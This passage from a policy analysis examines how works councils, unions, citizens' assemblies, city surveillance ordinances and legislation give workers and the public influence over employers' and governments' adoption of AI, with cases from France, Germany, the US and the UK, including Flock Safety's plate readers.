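French staff committees have a weaker right than German works councils, but several courts have enforced it strictly. A company with at least 50 employees has to consult its social and economic committee, an elected staff body, before introducing new technology. The company doesn't have to follow the committee's opinion. But it can't start using the technology until the consultation is over, according to Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026).

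The law firm CMS's *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l’IA* describes the first of these cases. In January 2024 a company told its committee that it planned to introduce several AI applications. The committee repeatedly asked for a formal consultation, but the company replied that it only had to inform the committee. The committee sued in June, and the company finally opened a consultation in September. In November the committee went back to court because the company had started using the applications without waiting for the committee's opinion. The company said it was still testing them.

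On 14 February 2025 the court in Nanterre rejected this defence. It found that the supposed test was a first stage of use, and suspended the applications until the consultation ended. Some had been running for several months, according to CMS's *Intelligence artificielle*.

| Date | Court | System | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Nanterre | Several AI applications in a "pilot" | Suspended until consultation ends |
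| July 2025 | Créteil | Generative AI at a press group | Suspended |
| September 2025 | Paris | New version of a personnel chatbot | No consultation needed for the new version |
| January 2026 | Nanterre | Two programs for recording employees' skills | Consultation needed |
| February 2026 | Paris | Four-month voluntary trial of Microsoft's Copilot | No consultation needed |
| May 2026 | Paris Court of Appeal | AI tools for editorial staff at a media company | Suspended until consultation ends |

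The Créteil court was the first to rule expressly that AI counts as a new technology under the consultation law, according to CMS's *L'IA suspendue*. Since then, courts have looked mostly at how a system affects people's work and less at how new it is. In the January 2026 case, CS Group France wanted to replace one piece of skills software with two others, Cornerstone Skills and Napta. At a meeting in September 2025, the committee asked to be consulted, and the company suspended the rollout pending a ruling, according to the judgment of the Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre (2026). CMS's *Déploiement de l'IA* reports that the old software already used AI and did much the same things. The court still required consultation because the company would extend the software from two business units to everyone and use its data in annual reviews.

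The same reasoning can favour the employer. The Paris court that allowed the Copilot trial noted that employees had volunteered and that the assistant wasn't meant for any particular job or task. It also found the claimed harms to health hypothetical. CMS's *Copilot 365 n'est pas un projet important* adds that a committee could still demand consultation if a trial went on so long that the result was a foregone conclusion. This limit is sensible because a short trial can give a committee something concrete to discuss, whereas a year-long one lets people build their work around the software.

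In the May 2026 appeal, the court held that the company had to consult the committee even though some employees had already used AI on their own initiative. The company had put its own editorial assistant on the intranet to transcribe recordings, rewrite text and suggest headlines. In both Paris and Hamburg, then, it mattered whether the employer had supplied the tool.

On 30 September 2026, a union at RATP, the Paris public transport operator, gave formal notice of a dispute, saying management had introduced AI without consulting elected representatives, according to ActuIA's *IA à la RATP* (2026).

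A French committee that wins in court gets time and information, but it cannot refuse the software. The company can switch the software back on once it has heard the committee's objections and the consultation has ended.

### Bargaining where there are no works councils

The United States has no German-style works councils, and unions represent only about one worker in ten. The best-known union agreement on AI is the one the Writers Guild of America reached with Hollywood studios in 2023, after a strike of almost five months. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but studios can't require them to, and must tell them if any material they hand over came from AI. Studios also can't credit AI as a writer or treat its output as source material, which could otherwise reduce a human writer's credit and pay.

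The writers bargained over the effects of AI that mattered most to them and left the studios free to buy it. They had the power to do this partly because studios need scripts and can't easily replace a whole profession during a strike. Call-centre agents rarely have that much power. The agreement lasted only until May 2026, so the writers could not count on keeping its terms without bargaining again.

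At Cal State, the faculty union and the university disagree about whether bargaining should cover the purchase of AI or only its effects. German works councils have an advantage because employers need their agreement before introducing a monitoring system.

### What representatives manage to do

Even German works councils often have little influence in practice. *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026) reports a 2025 telephone survey of managers at 440 German companies and works council members at 233 of them. It found that 53% of the councils took part in introducing new technology, but only 35% took part in planning it. Only 17% had used their right to an expert on AI.

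Works councils seem to be getting better at dealing with AI. The share that thought management gave them enough information to understand the AI in use rose from 25% in 2024 to 37% in 2025. The number of companies with a specific agreement on AI rose from 4 to 31. Among the 160 companies that took part in both years, it rose from 2 to 12, so the increase isn't just due to surveying different companies. All the companies had a works council and at least 50 employees, and large ones were overrepresented. Since cooperation was somewhat more common in larger companies, the average German works council may have less influence than these figures suggest.

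Employers and councils also argue about what counts as AI, which matters because councils have a right to a paid expert when a system is classed as AI. In 2025, 28% of councils reported disputes over this, up from 22%. *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management* (2026), a study of German companies, found that some participants didn't regard older machine-learning tools, such as those that estimate who is likely to quit, as "actual AI". It also describes how some personnel functions end up outside local works councils' jurisdiction.

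British call-centre workers are in a very similar situation to the insurer's agents but have fewer rights. For *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, Pannini and Benassi (2026) surveyed more than 700 workers in November 2025 and interviewed union representatives at eight call centres. Of the agents surveyed in telecoms and finance, 81.3% faced constant voice recording, typically with sentiment analysis, in which software assesses the emotions in a call. Representatives said that the results could change the variable part of an agent's pay by up to 40%, and many suspected that the software penalised certain accents. Employers had often consulted the representatives only after deciding to adopt the AI.

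Pannini and Benassi don't explain how they recruited the 700 workers. If they found them through unions, the sample probably over-represents call centres where workers are better organised than usual, and perhaps workers with complaints. The 81.3% is therefore not a reliable estimate for all British call centres. It also measures call recording, which doesn't always involve AI analysis. They give no figure for their finding that consultation happens late, but it is plausible, since even in Germany most works councils are not involved at the planning stage.

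Workers were less hostile to the software where they could challenge a score and a manager could correct it. Review may have made the scores fairer, or employers that offer review may also treat people better in other ways. Either way, a union could ask the employer to give someone time to listen to disputed calls, which would cost fairly little.

### Delay and protection for insiders

Critics say that consultation delays useful tools. Luther, a German law firm, complains that some works councils obstruct software just to exercise their rights. In France, employers should expect a delay of one month, or two if the committee brings in an expert, according to a legal note on Mondaq. If a company uses the software for three years, two months is about 6% of that time. An employer can avoid much of this delay by starting the consultation while it is still comparing products. In the first Nanterre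 case, the company caused most of the delay itself, because it waited about eight months after informing its committee before it opened a consultation. A delay is harder to justify if it mainly hurts outsiders, such as patients who would benefit from a better diagnostic tool.

Broader data don't suggest that works councils keep technology out. Schneider, Stettes and Vogel found no significant link between having a works council and how digital a German company was. About 10% of companies in the highly digital group had a council, as did about 10% in the less advanced group. In 2018, over 90% of managements agreed with their council from the outset or negotiated a solution.

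The most detailed study of what works councils do when employers introduce new technology is about industrial robots. In *Organized Labor Versus Robots*, Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025) used data on 17,721 production workers at 718 German plants. They matched workers at plants that first adopted robots between 2015 and 2018 with similar workers at plants without robots, then compared the effect of robots at plants with and without works councils.

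Adopting robots made workers about 4 percentage points more likely to keep their jobs at plants with a works council, but had no such effect at plants without one. This effect was strongest where employers could easily find replacements. Councils also kept wages for routine manual work about 3.5% higher, mainly because plants without councils cut them. Plants with councils were no less likely to adopt robots, and they trained many more of their workers when they did.

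Plants with councils also became more productive after adopting robots, producing about 30% more value per worker than plants without councils, compared with about 12% more beforehand. But the earlier gap is estimated so imprecisely that it may have been zero or as large as the later one, and each estimate uses only about 200 observations. Findeisen and his co-authors treat this part of the study as descriptive. Well-run plants may be more likely both to have a council and to get more out of their robots.

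The study partly supports the objection that works councils protect insiders. Plants with councils hired significantly fewer new workers around the time they adopted robots, while their total employment changed about as much as that of other plants. Some of the jobs that councils saved would therefore have gone to outsiders. There is still a case for protecting insiders, because older workers who lost their jobs to automation often stayed unemployed, while younger ones mostly found new work. But outsiders had no chance to argue against this protection.

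A robot behind a fence is also quite different from software that scores calls. A little evidence about AI itself comes from *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026), which analysed a 2024 survey of 28,007 employees in 35 European countries. Among people in jobs where generative AI could be useful, those with more say in decisions at work were more likely to use it. This counts against the idea that giving workers a say makes them reject AI. But employers that listen to their staff may also train them better, which could explain the result. The survey also measured people's own use of AI, not their attitude to being monitored by it. Countries where employees had more say on average showed no clear difference in AI use.

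Researchers still know little about how works councils affect the AI that companies buy. A project described in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption* is studying this question in Germany and runs until September 2028.

### EU proposals on algorithmic management

Algorithmic management means using software to assign, monitor or evaluate people's work. The EU's most specific rules on it apply only to digital platforms, such as delivery apps. Under a 2024 directive, platforms must inform and consult workers' representatives about these systems, and only a person may decide to close a worker's account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

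In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose rules on algorithmic management for all workplaces. The request alone gives workers no new rights, because only the Commission can propose such a law. The Commission has considered including the subject in a planned Quality Jobs Act. Parliament and the member states' governments would have to agree to any proposal, which often takes years. Until then, most employees depend on national law and, once it applies, the AI Act's notice duty.

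### Workplace rights under the four tests

Works councils are well informed when employers involve them during planning, because they can demand documents and have an expert explain them. But council members may not disclose business secrets that the employer has marked as confidential, so they might learn that the scoring software makes more mistakes with some accents and be unable to tell the callers.

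Codetermination gives workers more influence than any of the other rights, because the insurer can't start using the scoring software until the council or the conciliation committee has approved the terms. Consultation mostly gives workers a chance to persuade the employer, backed in France by the threat of a suspension. A union's influence depends on how much its members could disrupt the business by striking.

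The main weakness of works councils is their limited coverage, even among workers. Almost two-thirds of private-sector workers in Germany have no works council, and the share of private plants with one fell substantially between 2007 and 2022 (Kohaut and Schnabel, *The Demise of Works Councils in Germany*, 2024). Workers managed mostly by an app may not even be able to elect one, because their local sites often lack the on-site management that the law requires of an independent establishment (Simmons & Simmons, *No works council election for app/AI organisations*, 2025).

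Customers have no seat on a works council, and their interests can differ from the workers'. Agents might want the insurer to stop recording calls, while a caller might need the recording to prove what an agent promised her. Job applicants have no vote either, although German employers need the council's approval for their guidelines on whom to hire, including guidelines drafted with AI. A council might use this power to insist on fair criteria. It can also ask the employer to advertise every vacancy internally first, which helps the people who elected it. Future employees will have to work under whatever current ones accept, at least until the next council election, normally held every four years.

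Workplace agreements are fairly easy to reopen. A German employer or works council can end one with three months' notice, unless they have agreed otherwise. On subjects that need codetermination, the old terms stay in force until the two sides agree on new ones, so the insurer couldn't end the agreement and then use the scores as it liked. If the agents found that the software gave lower scores to people with certain accents, their council could demand new terms without waiting for the vendor's contract to run out.

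## Public consultation, local votes and the power to refuse

A works council can bargain over how agents' calls are scored, but nobody bargains for the callers, for people who claim benefits, or for drivers who pass a police camera. Companies, governments and city councils have tried to give these people a say in other ways, from online questionnaires to votes that can stop a purchase.

### From advice to binding decisions

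*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) ranks public processes by how much power they take from the organisation that would otherwise decide alone. The last column applies its levels to a council considering software to sort benefit claims.

| Level | What the public process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Officials choose the software |
| 1 | Informs the decision | Residents comment, and officials decide what to do about it |
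| 2 | Writes a decision that takes effect unless the organisation vetoes it by a fixed procedure | Residents set a limit on wrongful flags, which the council can overrule only by a recorded vote |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | A panel of residents can reject the software |
| 4 | Starts automatically when a set condition is met | Any tool that affects benefits goes to a panel |
| 5 | Also decides when and how to hold such processes | A permanent residents' body chooses which tools go to a panel |

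A higher level isn't always better, because a binding process can commit the council to a bad decision if the panel is unrepresentative or poorly informed. Most public exercises on AI so far have been at level 1.

### Consultations that AI companies run

In 2023 Anthropic recruited a roughly representative group of about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its model Claude. The company removed duplicate proposals, reworded the rest slightly and used them to train a research model. According to Ovadya and colleagues, it also used one of the rules to train a model it released. Meta has held similar forums, and OpenAI has paid for outside research on democratic processes.

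These exercises cover how a model behaves, because that is what its developer controls. Participants might ask for a model that is honest and treats everyone equally. An insurer could then use that model to score calls and set its agents' pay. Anthropic's participants could not decide whether an insurer should do this, and there was no particular reason for the agents to be among them.

A developer could ask the public which customer uses it should prohibit. This would bear more directly on the insurer's decision, but the resulting rules would bind only that developer's customers, and the insurer could buy from another developer.

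Companies also choose which questions to ask the public. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) cites interviews with people who work in AI, which suggest that commercial labs tend to consult quickly and narrowly, and seldom ask the public what problem a product should solve. A company may leave out a contentious subject deliberately or because of a deadline. In both cases, it keeps the right to decide which recommendations are feasible.

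### What governments have asked the public

In October 2025 the Canadian government held a 30-day online consultation on AI, open to anyone, and later published a national strategy called AI for All. In an article republished by Stuff, two McGill University professors complain that the strategy has little focus on safety or ethics and doesn't discuss who will decide the harder moral questions. They favour a strong regulator, so they would probably have criticised any strategy without one. But a month is a short time for a disability charity, for example, to find out what its members think about software that assesses their claims.

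California opened its online programme, Engaged California, to every resident in May 2026. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes that drew the most support. Participants wanted to hold AI companies accountable for harm, protect people and the environment from AI's use of resources, and have rules on where and how AI can be used safely. Governor Gavin Newsom's office says the recommendations will help guide policy, which leaves him free to choose among them.

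Online consultations attract people who already care about the subject. A citizens' assembly tries to avoid this by inviting people at random. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, says organisers then select from those who accept, so that the group matches the population in characteristics such as age, gender, ethnicity and income. Members hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Governments don't have to accept the recommendations, but in Ireland a parliamentary committee considers them first, and the government has to give reasons for rejecting any.

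Britain has held several smaller exercises of this kind on AI. In 2023 a People's Panel spent a week following the UK's AI Safety Summit and the events around it. Its members recommended a global governing body that would include citizens, and a place for citizens in the UK's own governance of AI (Davies, 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*). According to ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, the 40 people who attended workshops in Liverpool and Cambridge in September 2024 wanted legal safeguards against technology companies' influence over public services.

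In June 2026, the University of Edinburgh called for a standing UK citizens' assembly on AI. Its *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* supports this with the finding that 60% of UK adults feel they lack meaningful input. The proposal came from a March event that produced 16 recommendations, described in the university's *Governing the Future* (2026). The event's 99 participants came from various sectors and were not a random sample, so it was a stakeholder meeting rather than a citizens' assembly. The participants also wanted a law requiring any private company that gets access to Scottish health service data to show a public benefit.

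The UK government has used random selection for another technology, inviting 100 people from across Britain to contribute to its consultation on digital identity, according to Martin (2026), in *From 'Andy For Us' To 'Andy By Us'*. Ian Murray, the minister responsible, said that participants who still disagreed at the end at least understood the policy and could pass on their anxieties. But the government had announced the policy months earlier, so the participants were advising on how to carry it out.

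The assemblies closest to purchases have been local. *The Liverpool City Region Residents’ Assembly on Data and Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (Rempel, Leeming and colleagues, 2025) describes one whose results went into a charter for organisations to sign. An evaluation by the Civic Data Cooperative (2025) found that involving those organisations throughout helped persuade them to sign. Participants' views became more polarised, though most grew more positive about AI. A charter can influence many buyers at once, but signing one is easy, and its value depends on whether anyone checks what the signatories buy afterwards.

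Patients who spoke to an assembly in south-west England had already used purchased systems. South West Clinical Senate's *Citizens’ Assembly AI- CA Views* (2026) describes booking tools that couldn't handle complex conditions and software that misinterpreted or altered medication requests. People with visual impairments had trouble using the tools at all. The assembly wanted a consistent way to opt in or out, clear notice when AI is in use, a record of its errors, and staff to talk to. A health service could include most of these requests in the specification for its next purchase.

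### Cities that must vote before police buy

In some American cities, the police can acquire surveillance technology only if the elected council approves it in a public vote. Under a typical ordinance, the police publish a report on what a system does, what it costs and how it might affect people's rights, together with a policy on how they will use it. Residents can comment at a hearing before the vote. If the council approves the system, the police must report each year on how they have used it.

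The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups have promoted these laws, and at least 20 jurisdictions had passed one by 2021, according to *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation* (Saxena, Chambers and colleagues, 2025). The paper reports that the laws have slowed police purchases and involved community leaders in evaluations that the public seldom sees.

San Diego adopted its ordinance after a dispute over streetlights. In 2016 the city council approved sensors for thousands of streetlights, mainly to save energy and collect traffic data. The sensors included cameras, and by 2018 the police were using the footage in investigations, a use the council had not voted on. Many residents learned about the police use only the following year.

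Councils have rarely used these votes to refuse technology. In 2023, San Diego's council approved new streetlight cameras with licence-plate readers against the advice of its privacy board. In 2025, Oakland's council overruled its privacy commission and approved a contract for plate readers. The ordinances allow this because both boards only advise, and councillors may weigh car theft more heavily than a privacy expert would. But the police had to defend the cameras in public, and residents know how each councillor voted.

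Compliance is a more serious problem. San Diego's ordinance also covered technology that the city already owned, and officials found more than 300 items to review. The council had to extend the deadline and later narrowed the law. In Seattle, the researchers Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft found that city employees sometimes didn't recognise that a surveillance system relied on algorithms. In New Orleans, the police got around restrictions on facial recognition by receiving alerts from a private camera network, which nobody had brought to the council because the city hadn't bought it.

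Voters can also weaken these rules. In March 2024 San Franciscans passed a measure that lets the police try new surveillance technology for a year before seeking approval. This was a democratic decision, but officers could come to depend on a system within that year.

### Flock Safety's licence-plate readers

Flock Safety, a company in Atlanta, sells cameras that photograph passing vehicles. Its software reads each number plate and records details such as the car's make and colour. Police can search these records for a particular car or get an alert when it passes a camera.

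The cameras spread quickly because they are easy to get. Flock rents them out for roughly $3,000 a year each, so ten cost a town about $30,000 a year, and the town doesn't need to run its own computers. In some towns an official can approve that amount without a council vote. Shops and homeowners' associations also rent the cameras and can share what they record with the police. Police forces that share their records can search each other's, so each new customer makes the network more valuable to the rest, as in Arthur's model of lock-in. By 2025 Flock said it operated in more than 5,000 communities.

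Many residents objected to this sharing more than to the cameras themselves. In 2025 journalists found that local police had searched the network on behalf of federal immigration officers. A Texas sheriff's office had also searched it for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said the search was out of concern for her safety. Illinois officials found that Flock had broken state law by giving US border officers access to the state's data. A town that had approved cameras to find stolen cars could end up helping with arrests its council had never discussed.

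Austin let its contract for Flock cameras lapse in 2025, and other cities, including Evanston, Cambridge and Flagstaff, ended theirs. At least 30 places cancelled contracts or switched off their cameras between the start of 2025 and February 2026. That is less than 1% of the communities Flock says it serves, though many of the others may never have held a vote.

Even a clear refusal was not always final. Denver's council rejected an extension in May 2025, but the mayor kept the cameras running through shorter extensions that did not need council approval. In Evanston, Flock removed its cameras and then reinstalled them without permission, and the city covered them with bags. A city that leaves Flock may also buy plate readers from a competitor, which would address complaints about the company but not complaints about tracking cars.

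Police argue that the cameras help them find stolen cars, missing people and violent suspects. In December 2025, for example, the cameras helped police trace the car of a man who had shot students at Brown University. Flock has claimed its technology helps solve about 10% of reported crime in the United States, but the figure comes from a study by its own employees. The company says that its customers own their data and decide whom to share it with, that it deletes records after 30 days by default, and that it has tightened its controls on searches.

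These are good reasons for a town to vote for the cameras, but they don't justify skipping the vote. People whose cars are stolen have as much claim to be heard as people who don't want to be tracked. A town could also keep the cameras but stop sharing its records, which would preserve much of the cameras' local use.

### The power to contest

Opponents of Flock's cameras requested documents, went to council meetings and passed their findings to reporters, mostly without waiting to be consulted. Cohen and Suzor argue that this kind of pressure is essential and that attempts to democratise AI have neglected it.

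Letting groups challenge a decision afterwards can supplement polls and assemblies, which may both have predictable gaps. A poll shows what most people want, and most people may not notice a harm that falls on a few. Members of an assembly look for common ground, which can hide a disagreement or leave out people who didn't take part. A later challenge lets groups raise what the consultation missed. Organisations that expect one also have more reason to listen during the consultation.

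This is contestability in a broader sense than one person's right to appeal. The first of its three conditions is that people can organise. Most existing procedures are for individuals, so a claimant may be able to appeal against her own refusal while no charity can challenge the software that refuses hundreds of people. Lawsuits are hard to bring because the harm may be new or difficult to prove, and low damages deter lawyers. Without a formal route, groups rely on personal contacts or scandals, and companies listen most to groups that bring them revenue.

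The second condition is a separation of powers, in which several people or bodies can check a decision and none of them depends entirely on the organisation they are checking. For example, an internal auditor needs protection from dismissal. OpenAI's non-profit board was meant to check the company, but when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, pressure from staff and investors brought him back within days. Cohen and Suzor note that the board never gave those groups clear reasons, which made its decision look arbitrary.

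They also suggest letting public interest groups enforce the terms of government AI contracts. For example, if a vendor exceeded its contract's limit on wrongful flags and the council did nothing, a claimants' charity could go to court.

The third condition is information that the organisation doesn't control. Cohen and Suzor propose independent auditors, public databases where people can report problems, and a right to request documents from companies as well as governments. A database would especially help callers. One caller can't tell whether the insurer's software misjudged her because of her accent, but fifty similar reports would give a journalist or regulator a starting point for an investigation.

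Their best example is robodebt, an Australian government scheme that used automated calculations to demand repayment of benefits. It took complaints, a social media campaign, press coverage that began with a whistleblower, a class action, and inquiries by the ombudsman and the Senate to expose the scheme's errors and illegality; no single channel was enough. A royal commission followed. But all this happened after people had received unlawful demands for money, so robodebt is better evidence that contestation can end a bad system than that it can prevent one.

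Contestation also favours people who are skilled at it. Cohen and Suzor cite research on online participation in Madrid and Taiwan, where well-connected citizens coordinated to get their way. They answer that people will always organise, so it is better to recognise groups openly and help weaker ones take part. That would take money, which a benefit claimants' group could not reasonably expect from the vendor.

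### Unrepresentative, slow or staged

Random selection makes an assembly more representative, but it doesn't guarantee a place for the people a system affects most. Suppose 1% of residents have a disability that causes errors in the council's software. An assembly of 100 people chosen at random has a 37% chance of including none of them. People who accept the invitation may also differ from those who refuse in ways that organisers don't measure, such as how much they trust the government. An assembly about a system should therefore hear from the people the system affects, or reserve places for them.

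Some critics doubt that ordinary people know enough about AI to decide on it, and point to public fears about vaccines or genetically modified food. This objection applies more strongly to a referendum than to an assembly, whose members have time to question experts. It is weaker still on questions of values, because people can judge how many honest claimants it is acceptable to investigate without understanding a neural network.

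Participation also takes time. Martin describes residents of South Staffordshire spending five hours of a Saturday online discussing a local planning strategy, in one of many such sessions. Vendors can release several versions of a product in the time it takes to recruit an assembly. The members of a Swiss citizens' assembly on AI in 2025 thought AI might be developing too fast for politics. But an assembly could decide general questions, such as whether software may ever refuse a claim without a caseworker. Its answers would apply to later versions too, so it wouldn't have to examine each product.

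The most damaging objection to consultation is that organisations use it to win approval for decisions they have already made. The McGill professors call this "participation-washing" and argue that organisers typically bring the public in late, ask narrow questions and keep control of the decision. This can be worse than no consultation, because the organisation can then claim public support.

Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, suggests that before signing an AI contract, a public agency should publish a plain account of what data the system needs, who may use the data and who can suspend the system. The agency would give the people affected time to question the terms, then explain which of their concerns had changed the final agreement. If no agreement ever changed, residents could reasonably conclude that their concerns were being ignored.

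In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes a global citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. That would make it hard for either to control the result, but the assembly would also be easier for both to ignore.

### Rules for every buyer at once

A legislature can forbid a use of AI no matter who buys the system or how. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from data such as their voices, except for medical or safety reasons. An insurer in the EU therefore can't use call-scoring software to judge whether its agents sound cheerful enough, even if the feature arrives free in an update.

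A general ban also removes the pressure to keep up with competitors, since every insurer has to give up emotion scoring.

Britain is considering something similar. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, calls the existing law "patchy and confused" and notes that people often don't know when AI affects them. The committee thinks developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, because those organisations are often less able to spot the risks. According to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (2026), the committee's 20 recommendations include a ban on emotion inference and duties for developers to check their systems for risks. The committee can require the government to reply, but not to legislate.

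The McGill professors want a regulator that can refuse an AI system, as regulators can refuse a new drug. The public would set the standards it applies. They accept that AI is not a single product, but point out that a regulator could still rule on its use in particular settings, such as policing, hospitals or courts. This would combine public judgment about values with an authority that can enforce it. Requiring approval for every office tool would be too slow, so the legislature would have to choose which uses need it.

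#### Federal efforts to override state laws

In the United States, most new rules on buyers' use of AI have come from the states, and the Trump administration has tried to override many of them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered too burdensome.

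An executive order can't repeal a state's law. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, so the order called for officials to draft a bill. The bill was not to override state laws on child safety or on what state governments buy and use. Under such a bill, California could still set conditions for the AI its own agencies buy, but might lose the power to regulate a private employer's hiring software.

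The federal efforts have discouraged some state legislation but have not stopped states from passing laws. They were part of the reason Colorado weakened its AI law in May 2026, yet Maryland and New Jersey restricted surveillance pricing the same year. Legal challenges could still undo some of these laws.

Supporters of a single national rule argue that companies can't follow fifty different laws and that Congress represents all Americans. Both points are fair, and a federal law that set standards for hiring software would have at least as much democratic authority as a state's. But a federal law that cancelled the states' rules without replacing them would be little evidence of whether the public accepts such software, unless Congress had debated its use in hiring and not just the cost of conflicting laws.

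### Public channels under the four tests

| | Company consultation | Citizens' assembly | Local vote on a purchase | Legislation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | About the model, not its buyers | Good for members, limited for everyone else | Published before the vote | Public, but seldom about a particular purchase |
| Influence | The company decides | Usually advice | The council can refuse | Binding |
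| Coverage | Whoever the company recruits | A cross-section that may miss small groups | Residents, but only for their own city's purchases | Every buyer the law includes |
| Reversibility | The company can change its rules at any time | Depends on who acts on the advice | The council can decline to renew | Slow to change, but can end a use everywhere |

The insurer's callers gain almost nothing from a local vote, because no council approves a private company's software. Of the four, only legislation can affect that purchase without the insurer's cooperation. Callers may be too scattered to campaign for a law themselves, but an assembly could bring the problem to legislators' attention.

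Benefit claimants have more options because the buyer is public. A city could extend its surveillance ordinance to any software that affects people's income or housing, and require a new vote whenever officials want to use that software for another purpose. San Diego's streetlights show why the new vote matters. But San Diego also had a backlog of more than 300 items, so the list of covered systems should be short.
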